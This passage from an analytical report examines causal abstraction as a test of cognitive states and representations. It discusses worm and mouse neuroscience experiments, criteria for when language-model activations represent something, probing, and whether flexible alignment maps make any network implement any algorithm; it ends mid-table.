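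On this view, causes operate within each level. Boredom makes a person unhappy, and the neural pattern that constitutes boredom causes the pattern that constitutes unhappiness. A researcher who changed the first pattern by stimulating the brain would thereby change the boredom.

One worry is that the neurons then do all the causing and the cognitive state merely redescribes them. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, a talk for a 2026 conference, answers a version of this worry about patterns across many neurons. It relies on James Woodward's account of causation, which applies to variables at any level. When we test whether temperature matters to ignition, we hold other factors fixed, such as the amount of oxygen, but we can't change the temperature while holding the molecules' energies fixed, and it would be unreasonable to demand that. The talk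 also argues that population-level variables often explain better because they stay the same across animals and across changes in which neurons are active. This seems right, but it depends on showing that the population-level variable has the same effects however the neurons produce it.

### Two conditions on a cognitive state

Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues state that requirement as two conditions. Let *x* and *x′* be any two neural states that we assign to the same cognitive state, and let do(*x*) stand for an intervention that puts the brain into state *x*. The first condition concerns behaviour B:

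P(B = b | do(*x*)) = P(B = b | do(*x′*)) for every behaviour b.

The second concerns the cognitive state C at the next moment:

P(C_next = c | do(*x*)) = P(C_next = c | do(*x′*)) for every cognitive state c.

These are versions of the central condition for causal abstraction, with probabilities in place of definite outcomes.

Their example is an animal with four neural states, x₁ to x₄, and three behaviours: moving, feeding and resting. The first two neural states form a cognitive state called foraging, and the last two form one called recuperating. The percentages in this table are made up to show how the conditions work.

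| Neural state now | Move / feed / rest | x₁ next | x₂ next | x₃ next | x₄ next | Foraging next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 50 / 40 / 10 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| x₂ | 50 / 40 / 10 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| x₃ | 10 / 20 / 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| x₄ | 10 / 20 / 70 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 30 |

The first two rows give the same chances for each behaviour, so they meet the first condition. They lead to different neural states, but the total chance of foraging next is 80% for both, so they also meet the second. The last two rows meet both conditions as well. We can therefore replace the four neural states with two cognitive states without losing any information about the animal's behaviour or its later cognitive states. "Make the animal forage" also becomes a well-defined intervention, because it makes no difference whether we put the brain into x₁ or x₂.

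Now suppose x₂ leads to the four neural states with chances of 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. The behaviour columns don't change, so the first condition still holds. But the chance of foraging next is now 80% from x₁ and 50% from x₂, so the second condition fails.

This failure would show up in a record of the animal's cognitive states. An animal that has just switched from recuperating to foraging must be in x₁, so its chance of stopping at the next step is 20%. If it continues, it is in x₁ with probability 3/4 and in x₂ with probability 1/4, and its chance of stopping rises to 27.5%. The time the animal has spent foraging therefore helps predict whether it will stop, but the two-state model has no variable for that time.

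Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues use this kind of dependence on the past to test the second condition. A sequence has the Markov property if, once we know the present state, knowing earlier states doesn't help us predict the next one. A pendulum's position alone lacks this property because the pendulum could be swinging either way, but its position and momentum together have it. If a sequence of cognitive states has the Markov property, Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues infer that the second condition holds, and that the states we observe following a given state are the ones that would follow if we produced that state by intervention.

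Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues define only interventions that set the entire neural state at once. To analyze the equality circuit, a researcher must also be able to change B2 without changing B1. The paper leaves interventions on separate variables to future work, so its method finds the states a system passes through but not yet the steps of an algorithm.

### The cognitive states of a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and a small range of movements. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues used recordings of 107 to 131 neurons in each of five immobilised worms, published by Saul Kato and colleagues in 2015. Each recording lasted 18 minutes, with about 2.85 measurements per second, or roughly 3,000 in total.

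The worms could not crawl, so Kato and colleagues inferred what each worm would have been doing from the activity of neurons with known links to movement. Their labels were forward crawling, slowing, ventral turns (towards the belly), dorsal turns (towards the back) and three kinds of reversal. An eighth label covered the roughly 1% of moments that were unclear.

Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues first trained 28 simple classifiers, one for each pair of labels, to estimate from neural activity which label was more likely. They excluded the eight neurons used to assign the labels. Combining the classifiers' votes gave the correct label 92.2% of the time on average, and between 89.4% and 95.6% of the time for individual worms.

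Each moment had a list of 28 probabilities. A standard clustering method grouped moments with similar lists, and each group became a cognitive state. Neural activity at two moments in the same group therefore provided similar evidence about behaviour, even if the activity itself looked quite different.

Finally, the researchers tested for the Markov property by measuring how much the state before the present one helped predict the next. They compared the result with 1,000 simulated sequences that had the property exactly. The p-value was the share of simulated sequences that seemed to depend on the past more than the real one did, and a value below 0.05 counted as evidence against the property. The clustering method starts from random guesses and can give different groups each time, so they ran it 100 times for each number of states from 2 to 20 and kept the run with the highest p-value.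 Every number of states from 3 to 19 passed the test, and 7 had the highest average p-value.

The states revealed two cycles that both start and end with a sustained reversal. In one, the worm makes a ventral turn, slows down and begins another reversal. Biologists call repeated turns of this kind a pirouette. In the other cycle, the worm makes a dorsal turn, alternates between crawling forward and slowing down, and ends the run with a different kind of reversal. Both cycles appeared in all five worms, although the model needed four states to show them in two of the worms and only three in the others.

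The clustering used no information about the order of events, so it is encouraging that it found pirouettes and forward runs, which biologists already knew about. It also separated two kinds of slowing that Kato and colleagues had given one label. Slowing after a ventral turn usually leads to one kind of reversal, and slowing after a dorsal turn usually leads to another. When both share a label, the worm seems to remember which way it turned, which is why the behaviour labels alone failed the Markov test in the third worm (p = 0.015).

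The models also make predictions about how a worm chooses its next turn. The third worm alternated between two cognitive states during sustained reversals. It moved into a ventral turn about 18 times as often from one state as from the other (3.04% versus 0.17%), while dorsal turns were about equally common from both. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues compared average neural activity in such states across all the worms and predict that raising activity in the AVB pair of neurons and lowering it in the AVE pair would make a turn more likely.

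### How strong is the evidence from worms?

These recordings can't establish the first condition, which is about the effects of interventions on behaviour, because nobody stimulated a neuron. A neuron might predict a ventral turn only because an unrecorded neuron drives both. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues accept this, and claim only that their states are consistent with observed behaviour. They argue that this is still a useful start, because Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues proved that groups based on causal effects can almost always be found by merging groups based on observation. Researchers would therefore need only about as many interventions as there are cognitive states, rather than one for each of thousands of neural states.

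Another problem is that the worms never moved, so their behaviour was labelled from neural activity. The 92.2% accuracy therefore measures how well some neurons predict others, and leaving out the eight neurons used for labelling doesn't fully prevent circularity if other neurons closely follow them. The researchers also divided the moments at random between training and testing. Consecutive measurements were about a third of a second apart, so many test moments had near copies in the training data, which probably inflated the accuracy.

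The choice of the best run out of 100 weakens the Markov test. Suppose that none of the clusterings has the Markov property, and that the test correctly rejects each one 95% of the time. If the 100 runs were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

The real runs used the same data and often gave similar groups, so the true figure is lower, but choosing the highest p-value clearly makes passing more likely. It also makes the comparison unfair to the behaviour labels, which were tested only once. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues considered choosing the clustering on one part of the data and testing it on the rest, but decided against it because a smaller test set would be less likely to reveal a violation. That is a real drawback, but using all the data doesn't remove the selection bias.

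Even without this selection, a failure to find dependence on the past would not show that there was none. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend treating a model learned from recordings alone as a set of predictions for experiments. The test is especially weak for models with many states. With 19 states, there are 19³, or 6,859, possible sequences of three states, but only about 3,000 moments to observe them.

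Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues don't regard the wide range of passing models as a problem, because a researcher can choose how fine a description to use. This is reasonable in principle. We can measure temperature in whole degrees or in tenths, and both may be precise enough to predict ignition. But it means that the method doesn't establish how many cognitive states a worm has. They acknowledge that the states also depend on the labels that the researchers chose. The temperature analogy is misleading because temperature helps to explain melting and pressure as well as ignition, whereas nobody has shown that the worm's states explain anything beyond these eight labels.

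I find the two cycles more convincing than the p-values because the cycles recur in every worm and match what biologists had seen in moving animals.

Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues' weakest conclusion is their suggestion that the worm's choices between turns may be partly random. They argue that an unrecorded neuron influencing these choices would make the sequence depend on its past. But the recordings covered fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and an unrecorded neuron whose activity varied unpredictably from moment to moment would also make the choices look random.

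Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues define a cognitive state as a causally meaningful abstraction of a neural state, so the worm's states count as cognitive even though they concern crawling and turning. They point out that harder tasks would require richer states. For example, if an animal has to remember a picture and choose its match later, neural states that hold different pictures lead to different choices, so they can't belong to the same cognitive state.

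### Silencing a movement plan

Experiments on mice have tested how the brain holds a memory of this kind. Neuroscience News' *Left or Right?* describes a task in which a mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits 1.3 seconds, and then licks to the left or the right. During the wait, the activity of neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area at the front of each hemisphere, predicts which side the mouse will choose.

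Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence premotor cortex in one or both hemispheres while mice planned a movement. They also cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. The table compares three ways the brain might hold the plan.

| Possible organisation | One side silenced briefly | Both sides silenced briefly | Connection cut |
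|---|---|---|---|
| Each side holds the plan alone | That side loses the plan | Both lose it | Each keeps it |
| Each side needs the other | Both lose the plan | Both lose it | Both lose it |
| Each side can hold the plan and restore the other | That side recovers the plan | Both lose it | Each keeps it |

The results match the last row. After Li and colleagues silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. After they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return by the end of the wait. After they cut the connection between the hemispheres, each hemisphere could still maintain a plan.

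*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this experiment to show why a single intervention is rarely enough. Silencing both sides shows that the area matters to the plan, but all three organisations would produce that result. The researchers had to compare several interventions to identify how the two sides work together. The same reasoning applies to the majority-vote network described earlier, and perhaps to the monkeys whose decisions survived the silencing of area LIP.

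"Plans to lick left" fits the second condition for a cognitive state. When only one hemisphere holds the plan, the other soon recovers it, so this neural state has much the same future as one in which both hemispheres hold the plan. But *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*, a review of research on the mouse cortex, reports that silencing one side during the wait biases the mouse towards licking on that side. If the mouse had to respond before the silenced side recovered, the two neural states would affect behaviour differently, which would break the first condition. A model with just two states, "left" and "right", may therefore be true of undisturbed and recovered brains but not of a brain with one side silent.

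Li and colleagues' interventions removed a plan but did not replace it with another. An interchange intervention would copy the activity for "left" into a mouse that was planning to lick right, and the mouse should then lick left. Wang, Abe and colleagues (2025) instead studied how the plan becomes so robust, by tracking the same neurons in one hemisphere as mice learned.

### Stimulating an affective state

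An affective state is an emotion-like condition, such as fear or aggressiveness, that can vary in strength and outlast whatever triggered it. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) studied a group of neurons deep in the brains of male mice. They found that one combined measure of the neurons' activity followed the intensity of aggressive behaviour and changed only slowly.

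A line attractor is a system that behaves like a ball in a long, level trough. A push along the trough moves the ball to a new resting place, but a push up the side has no lasting effect because the ball rolls back. The position along the trough could therefore store how aggressive a mouse is. However, recordings can't show whether the recorded neurons store this value themselves or just follow a slowly changing signal from elsewhere.

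Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating the neurons directly. Their equipment required the mouse's head to stay still, so the mouse couldn't fight. But in freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor were the same whether the mouse was fighting or watching others fight.

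The researchers recorded each mouse while it watched a fight and fitted a model with two main dimensions. The first, *x*₁, changed slowly and corresponded to position along the trough, while the second, *x*₂, changed quickly and corresponded to position up the side. They then removed the other mice, picked five neurons that contributed strongly to one dimension, and stimulated them with two-second pulses of light, with 20 seconds between pulses.

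The model predicts very different results for the two dimensions. If a push decays with a time constant τ, the share that remains after *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/τ). Vinograd and colleagues measured time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds for *x*₁. If τ is 100 seconds, 82% of a push remains after 20 seconds. If pulses come 20 seconds apart and each adds one unit, the activity just before the next pulse is 0.82, then 1.49, then 2.04. With a time constant of 5 seconds, less than 2% would remain and almost nothing would build up.

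Activity along *x*₁ built up with each pulse up to the third in eight mice, then stopped rising. The rise also occurred in *x*₁ neurons that the researchers had not stimulated. In seven mice, stimulating *x*₂ neurons produced brief activity that soon faded. When the researchers first moved the activity along *x*₁ and then stimulated *x*₂ neurons, the activity returned to its new position on the line, not to where it had started. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move the activity along either one.

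These results are strong evidence that the neurons do more than follow an outside signal, since there was no longer a fight to watch. Vinograd and colleagues also found that stimulating single *x*₁ neurons raised activity in other *x*₁ neurons but had little effect on *x*₂ neurons. Activity along *x*₁ lasted longer after a fight in mice with stronger links between *x*₁ neurons. Link strength accounted for 87% of the variation in duration, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight mice.

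This experiment comes much closer to testing the second condition than the worm study did. The researchers gave the same pulses to the model they had fitted beforehand, and its activity along *x*₁ built up in a similar way. They therefore compared the effects of matching interventions on a high-level model and on a brain, as causal abstraction requires. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* cites the experiment as evidence that researchers can intervene on population-level variables. In this case they intervened by changing particular neurons, just as we heat a gas by speeding up its molecules.

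But the experiment doesn't test the first condition, because stimulation produced no obvious change in the behaviour of the restrained mice. The claim that *x*₁ stores aggressiveness rests on other evidence, including the link Nair and colleagues found in fighting mice. Earlier researchers had also provoked aggression by reactivating neurons that respond to watching fights, but these may not have been the neurons that form the line attractor. *x*₁ is therefore better established as a variable in the brain's dynamics than as an aggressive state. A fuller test would move activity along *x*₁ in a freely moving mouse and check whether the mouse became more likely to attack, and by the same amount whichever *x*₁ neurons the researchers used.

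### From neurons to human language

Researchers can rarely stimulate chosen neurons in people, so most proposals about human cognitive states rely on recordings. *The Metastable Mind* (2026) proposes that the units of everyday cognition are neural states, which are patterns of activity that stay fairly stable for a while before others replace them. These states are short in the regions that first receive sensory information and long in frontal and temporal regions. A single long state in one region may therefore overlap with many short ones in another, which makes it hard to assign a person one cognitive state at a time. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues suggest learning a separate model for each kind of behaviour and then studying how the models affect one another, but they have not yet tried this. Their definition of a cognitive state also requires neural states in the same group to have the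 same effects, so a stable pattern does not necessarily qualify.

Understanding a sentence requires at least a long-term store of words and a way of combining them as they arrive. Psychologists have proposed many algorithms for this, but, as with the equality circuit and its rivals, a good fit to behaviour is weak evidence that the brain uses a particular one. In *Neurobiological Causal Models of Language Processing*, Fitz, Hagoort and Petersson (2024) therefore propose starting from the neurons and building models of language from parts that neurobiologists already understand.

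By a "causal model" they mean a set of equations for the physical processes in the brain, and they distinguish this from the causal models used in this report. In outline, the equations are

d*s* = P(*s*, *i*, *m*) d*t* + noise  
d*m* = L(*m*, *s*, *t*) d*t* + noise.

Here *s* is the state of the neurons, such as their voltages, *i* is the incoming speech or text, and *m* contains slower-changing properties such as connection strengths. P describes how the brain processes language from moment to moment, and L describes how it learns and develops. Neurobiology limits what P and L can be. For example, a connection between neurons does not switch between exciting and inhibiting, whereas a weight in an artificial network can change sign during training.

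Fitz and colleagues say that an algorithm is a valid abstraction only if scientists can show how it reduces to the neurobiology, and that until then it may well be spurious. Causal abstraction is one exact way to check such a reduction. But the demand is too strong if it means we should distrust every algorithm until we have a detailed model of the neurons. The experiments on mice tested high-level claims about plans and aggression without such a model.

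A simulation of the language system built from realistic neurons would still be very useful, because researchers could perform interchange interventions on it that they can't perform on people. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues expect to make progress without such detailed models, which they think will be impractical to build by hand for large brains. They would use machine learning to relate neural activity to behaviour, then check the result with about one intervention per cognitive state. For language, that would mean putting a person's brain into chosen states while the person listens or speaks, which is far beyond anything done in the experiments on worms and mice.

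## When does an internal state represent something?

When we say that a child runs the equality circuit, we mean that something in her brain has the causes and effects of B2 and that it represents the faces as having the same expression. Without the second claim, the circuit would describe only switches controlling other switches, and we could not say that the child was comparing faces. Computation in general also depends on representation. As Geiger and colleagues point out, a row of marks on a computer's tape counts as a number only because we take it to represent one.

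Representations also let a single explanation cover many cases. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that reliably reaches a bird feeder under varying conditions. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, the same explanation works each time, whereas an explanation in terms of neurons and muscles would differ for every route.

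Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any activation between input and output. In that sense every network has many representations, so finding one explains nothing. Philosophers therefore want a stricter test.

### Three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, collects three criteria that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. A state represents a property in a given task if:

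1. **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
2. **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong about the property.

Information here is a statistical quantity. It measures how much our uncertainty about a property Z falls when we learn the state R:

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R),

where H is uncertainty in bits. Let Z be whether the two faces match, and suppose all four combinations of smiling and frowning faces are equally likely. Z then has one bit of uncertainty. B2 removes all of it, so B2 carries one bit. A3 carries none, because one face alone gives no clue about whether the pair matches. In the hand-built network, H₃ carries only 0.31 bits by itself, but H₃ and H₄ together carry the full bit.

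The philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" in a stronger sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that a state carries Dretske's kind of information only if what it indicates is true. The statistical kind allows for error. For example, smoke is evidence of fire even though there is sometimes smoke without fire.

To test whether a system uses a state's information about a property, Harding proposes removing that information, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the system does worse. B2 passes, since replacing it with a coin toss would make the circuit right only half the time. The total printed on the cash register's receipt fails, because altering it does not affect how much change the customer gets.

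In a trained network, it is difficult to change one piece of information without affecting others. Harding imagines the language model BERT choosing between "wave" and "waves" in "The man with the children … at us". If we tried to erase the information about which nouns are singular, we might accidentally scramble the information about the sentence's structure. BERT would then do worse for a reason unrelated to our hypothesis.

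Harding tests for misrepresentation by changing the state to represent the input more accurately and checking whether the output improves. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If we are right, changing the activations to encode "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

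We can make B2 wrong by intervening on it. In this table the child sees two diamonds and two smiling faces, so both pairs match and the correct answer is always "yes".

| | B1 | B2 | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B2 set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B1 and B2 both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

In the second row, B2 misrepresents the faces as different and the answer is wrong. Setting B2 back to 1 corrects the answer, as Harding's test requires. In the last row, B1 and B2 are both wrong, but the errors cancel out. The test works only if the other variables are right, so it would miss the error in B2 here, because correcting B2 alone would make the answer wrong.

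A wrong answer can also follow from a correct internal state, as when Llama added correctly but named the wrong month.

Yetman uses similar cases to argue against the third criterion. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round reliably gets lost, but a driver who uses only highways does well with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. Accuracy does not explain success by itself, and inaccuracy does not explain failure, so Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of the definition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also calls the criterion redundant for its purposes.

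The map example shows that an error explains a failure only if we know how the system uses the state. But it does not show that a representation could be incapable of error, since the second driver's map is still wrong about the smaller streets.

Yetman's other objection is that Harding ties each representation to one task. A map of Toronto should help explain every journey its owner makes in the city, not just the trip from the station to a particular shop. Yetman instead requires a state to support reliable behaviour connected in general with the property it is said to represent. This makes a claim about representation more useful but harder to test, because an experiment on one task tests only part of the claim.

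### Why decoding is not enough

Decoding shows only that a state carries information. Millière and Buckner give the example of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, we might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represented the word.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for the difference between information that can be decoded from brain activity and information the brain uses in human vision. They used two sets of brain scans, each from 15 people who had looked at pictures of objects. For each small cluster of voxels, the tiny cubes that make up a scan, they trained a classifier to draw a boundary between the activity patterns for two categories, such as animate and inanimate objects. If the brain relies on the same patterns, objects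 whose patterns are far from the boundary should be easy to categorise, and those whose patterns are near it should be hard. They tested whether distance from the boundary predicted how quickly people categorised the same pictures. Fifty people did each categorisation task online, none of whom had been scanned.

| Categories | Voxels with decodable information | Voxels that predicted reaction times |
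|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first set | 11,745 | 6,410, for animate objects only |
| Face or body, first set | 10,661 | 226, for faces only |
| Human or animal, first set | 4,863 | 0 |
| Animate or inanimate, second set | 8,824 | 2,015, for animate objects only |
| Food or not food, second set | 1,092 | 154, for non-food objects only |

Information about whether an object was animate was present throughout the visual areas the researchers examined, and even in prefrontal cortex. But it predicted reaction times in only some of these areas, mainly those involved in the middle and later stages of visual processing.

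Grootswagers and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from either column. The brain might combine information that failed their test over a larger area, or use it in a different task, and information that passed might only accompany what the brain uses. *Decoding the Brain* likewise argues that predicting behaviour is better evidence than decoding alone but still not enough. The earlier experiments on area LIP in monkeys show why.

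Researchers can make a piece of information useless for a network's task and then check whether the network's activations still contain it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary examples. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the tense of new sentences from each network's activations.

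The probes identified tense correctly 78% to 83% of the time for networks whose task did not require it and 80% to 83% of the time for networks whose task did, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for probes that identified whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%, still better than guessing.

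These were small networks of a kind that predates current language models, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems, but the warning still applies. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much a model's behaviour depends on the information. After decoding number representations in Llama, Feucht and colleagues altered them to test whether the model uses them.

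### Is it an error or a different algorithm?

B2 was wrong in the table only because we interfered with it. We would like to say that a state in a trained network can be wrong without interference, but this is harder to justify.

Suppose a network compares pairs drawn from ten faces, which gives 100 ordered pairs. Some of its activations behave exactly like B2 for 99 of these pairs. But when a grin comes before a smirk, these activations take the values that normally mean "same". If the shapes match, the network answers "yes" when it should answer "no". The equality circuit is only approximately true of this network, but it suggests a natural explanation for the error: the network misrepresents the grin and the smirk as the same expression.

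A rival circuit replaces B2 with a variable that is 1 if the faces match or if a grin comes before a smirk. The rival predicts all 100 cases. It also removes the misrepresentation, because the variable is correct to be 1 when a grin comes before a smirk. On this account, the network runs a slightly odd algorithm perfectly. Its answer is still wrong for the task, but none of its internal states misrepresents anything. We could add an exception for any other mistake in the same way.

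Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the rival's rule. Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, such a network under their definition implements the rival, not the equality circuit. We can call the mistake a misrepresentation only if we prefer the simpler model even though it is less accurate.

One reason to prefer the simpler algorithm is that it may better predict what happens in new situations. If a child who succeeds with faces can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the equality circuit predicts that she can compare arrows too. The rival's exception for grins and smirks adds nothing here. If we keep adding exceptions, we eventually get a list of stored answers, which predicts nothing about new objects.

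This gives us reason to expect the simpler model to do better, but it doesn't guarantee it. The network might confuse grins with smirks in either order and in both pairs. A model in which a smirk counts as a grin would then be nearly as simple as the equality circuit and would predict more cases correctly. Researchers can test more pairs to find out whether the mistake is isolated. If it is, treating it as an error loses very little accuracy. If it is part of a pattern, the network probably makes a coarser comparison than the one we attributed to it.

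Learning provides a different reason. Geiger and colleagues cite the "forward-looking" theory of content that Cameron Buckner proposed in 2022. If a system corrects itself after a wrong answer, the equality circuit can serve as an ideal that the system moves towards. A child who looks again at the smirk and changes her mind has treated her first judgement as a mistake, and the rival circuit leaves this out.

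This reason works well for children and for networks that are still learning. It is less clear how it applies to a network whose weights no longer change, unless another part of the larger system detects and corrects its errors. It also makes the answer depend on the corrections. If the training examples wrongly labelled the grin and the smirk as a match, further training would move the network towards the rival.

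### What gives a state its content?

All of this assumes that we know what B2 represents. According to functionalists, a state's causal role determines what it represents. On this view, B2 represents whether the faces match because the faces determine its value and its value affects the answer in the way that a match or mismatch should. Geiger and colleagues suggest that parts of a brain or network can inherit their content from the high-level variable they correspond to. In the hand-built network, H₃ and H₄ together would represent whether the faces match because they play the role of B2.

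When the alignment map is complicated, it is harder to say what inherits the content. In the circuit described earlier, D1 records whether the first pair matches and D2 computes the final answer directly. To make it behave as if the faces matched, we would have to replace D2's rule with one that copies D1. Geiger and colleagues say that in such cases we have to identify the representation with an operation on the system rather than a set of its states. This stretches the ordinary idea of a representation as something in the head that stands for something else.

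Functionalism about B2 also assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. If A3 and A4 stood for arrows instead of faces, the circuit would be the same, but B2 would represent whether the arrows pointed the same way. So the connections inside the circuit cannot determine what B2 represents without some link to the outside world.

Shea's theory adds a condition about the system's history. In Harding's summary, a state represents a property if it carries information that helps explain how the system performs a function, and the function must be a reliable behaviour that evolution or learning has stabilised. This seems to imply that if two networks had identical weights, one through training and the other by luck, only the trained one would represent anything. Applying the theory also requires knowing what a system learned to do. Harding points out that this is uncertain for language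 models, which first learn to predict text, are then trained further with different goals, and can also pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

Michael Rescorla and Oron Shagrir, whom Geiger and colleagues also cite, give content a larger role in determining which computation a system performs. For example, a device might produce a high voltage when its two inputs match. It computes "same" if a high voltage means "yes" and "different" if it means "no". The causes and effects are identical in both cases, so something else must determine which description is correct. Their view reverses the functionalist order of explanation, because we would need to know what the states mean before we could say which algorithm the system runs.

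Geiger and colleagues prefer to define implementation without relying on content, but they agree that causal role is not enough to predict how a system will learn or handle new cases. Prakash and colleagues' swaps are good evidence that the language model Llama uses the information in the copied activations, but the swaps would work equally well whether those activations represented a drink or only the word for it. Yetman argues that language models have representations but takes no position on which of these they represent.

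## Could any network be said to run any algorithm?

If a state gets its content from its causal role, then what a network represents depends on which algorithm it runs. But if every network ran every algorithm, we couldn't use this to learn what a particular network represents. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the usual definitions of running an algorithm imply that every network runs every algorithm.

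### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every program of a certain simple kind, and in 1992 John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running a word processor. Both were objecting to the popular theory that a system runs a program if we can match its states to the program's so that each step in the program corresponds to a step in the system.

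If matching states were enough, a rock warming in the sun could be said to run the equality circuit. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the circuit goes through three states: the inputs arrive, then B1 becomes 1 and B2 becomes 0, then C becomes 0. The rock also goes through three states, at 10, 11 and 12 degrees. We can let 10 degrees stand for the inputs, 11 for the values of B1 and B2, and 12 for the value of C, so that every step of the circuit has a matching step in the rock. The same method works for any other program if the rock goes through enough different states.

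The match covers only what actually happened, not what the rock would have done if both faces had been smiling. No part of the rock corresponds to B2 alone, because one temperature stands for B1 and B2 together. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system runs a program only if it has a separate part for each component of the program's state, and the causal relations among those parts match the program's. For a rock to run the equality circuit, changing only the part for B2 would have to change the part for C as the circuit specifies.

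Chalmers's condition is close to constructive abstraction, and it deals well with the objection that even a rock could be said to run any algorithm. But trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units, so researchers use an alignment map to find the variables. If the map can be as complicated as we like, we again face the problem that any network could be said to run any algorithm.

### A theorem about networks

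*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a network implements every algorithm for its task if we allow any reversible alignment map within each layer. "Implements" here means that the network passes every test by interchange intervention. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
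2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

We can illustrate the proof with the sixteen inputs of the equality task. We number them from 0 to 15 by reading A1 to A4 as a binary number, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is input 13. Because the layer has a different state for each input, a reversible map can re-describe that state with three coordinates that each contain the input's number. For input 13, the coordinates are 13, 13, 13. The first stands for B1, the second for B2, and the third is spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can work out B1 from the first and B2 from the second.

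Now we swap B1 from input 8, which is 1, 0, 0, 0, into the run on input 13. The coordinates become 8, 13, 13. No ordinary run produces unequal coordinates, so we can still choose which activations this combination stands for. The equality circuit predicts "yes", so we choose activations from which the later layers answer "yes". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because slightly different activations lead to slightly different outputs, a whole region of activations gives "yes", and it has enough room to give every combination its own activations and keep the map reversible.

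We can do the same for the crosswise circuit, whose first variable, E1, records whether A1 equals A3. The table uses the same base and sources as the earlier comparison of the two circuits.

| Source | Coordinates after the swap | Answer needed if the first coordinate is B1 | Answer needed if it is E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 4, 13, 13 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 13, 13 | Yes | No |
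| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 13, 13 | No | Yes |

The last two columns use the same network and differ only in the map. To build either map, we have to work out the circuit's answer for each combination and then find activations that produce it. So the combining that the hypothesis attributes to the network happens in the map. Sutter and colleagues themselves call this extreme overfitting, which means fitting the particular cases instead of a pattern behind them.

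Chalmers's reply does not help here, because each variable has its own coordinate and the network gives the predicted answer after every swap. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the old ones.

The assumptions are reasonable for an idealised network. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the design behind current language models, gives every input different activations with probability 1 when its weights are random. They also ran a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs, in ten trials, and never found two with the same activations. But the proofs assume that activations are exact real numbers. A computer rounds them, so one coordinate can't identify every possible text. The theorem also doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples.

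### What flexible maps find in practice

Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiment on the equality task with three kinds of map. The simplest used individual units, the second was linear, as in the original experiment, and the most flexible was a reversible neural network with up to ten layers. With linear maps, the score for the equality circuit fell sharply in the third layer, as before. With the flexible map, it was nearly perfect in every layer. So the evidence that the first layer carries the two relations and later layers combine them depends on using only linear maps. Flexible maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

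A more worrying result comes from networks that researchers had trained to implement a known algorithm, using interchange intervention training. The task has three pairs of objects, and P, Q and R stand for whether the first, second and third pairs match. The answer is "true" if P and Q are both true or Q and R are both true, or equivalently, if Q is true and at least one of P and R is true. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" as its intermediate variables, while the other computes "Q" and "P or R".

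| Algorithm built into the network | IIA of the "P and Q", "Q and R" algorithm, linear map | IIA of the Q, "P or R" algorithm, linear map | Flexible map |
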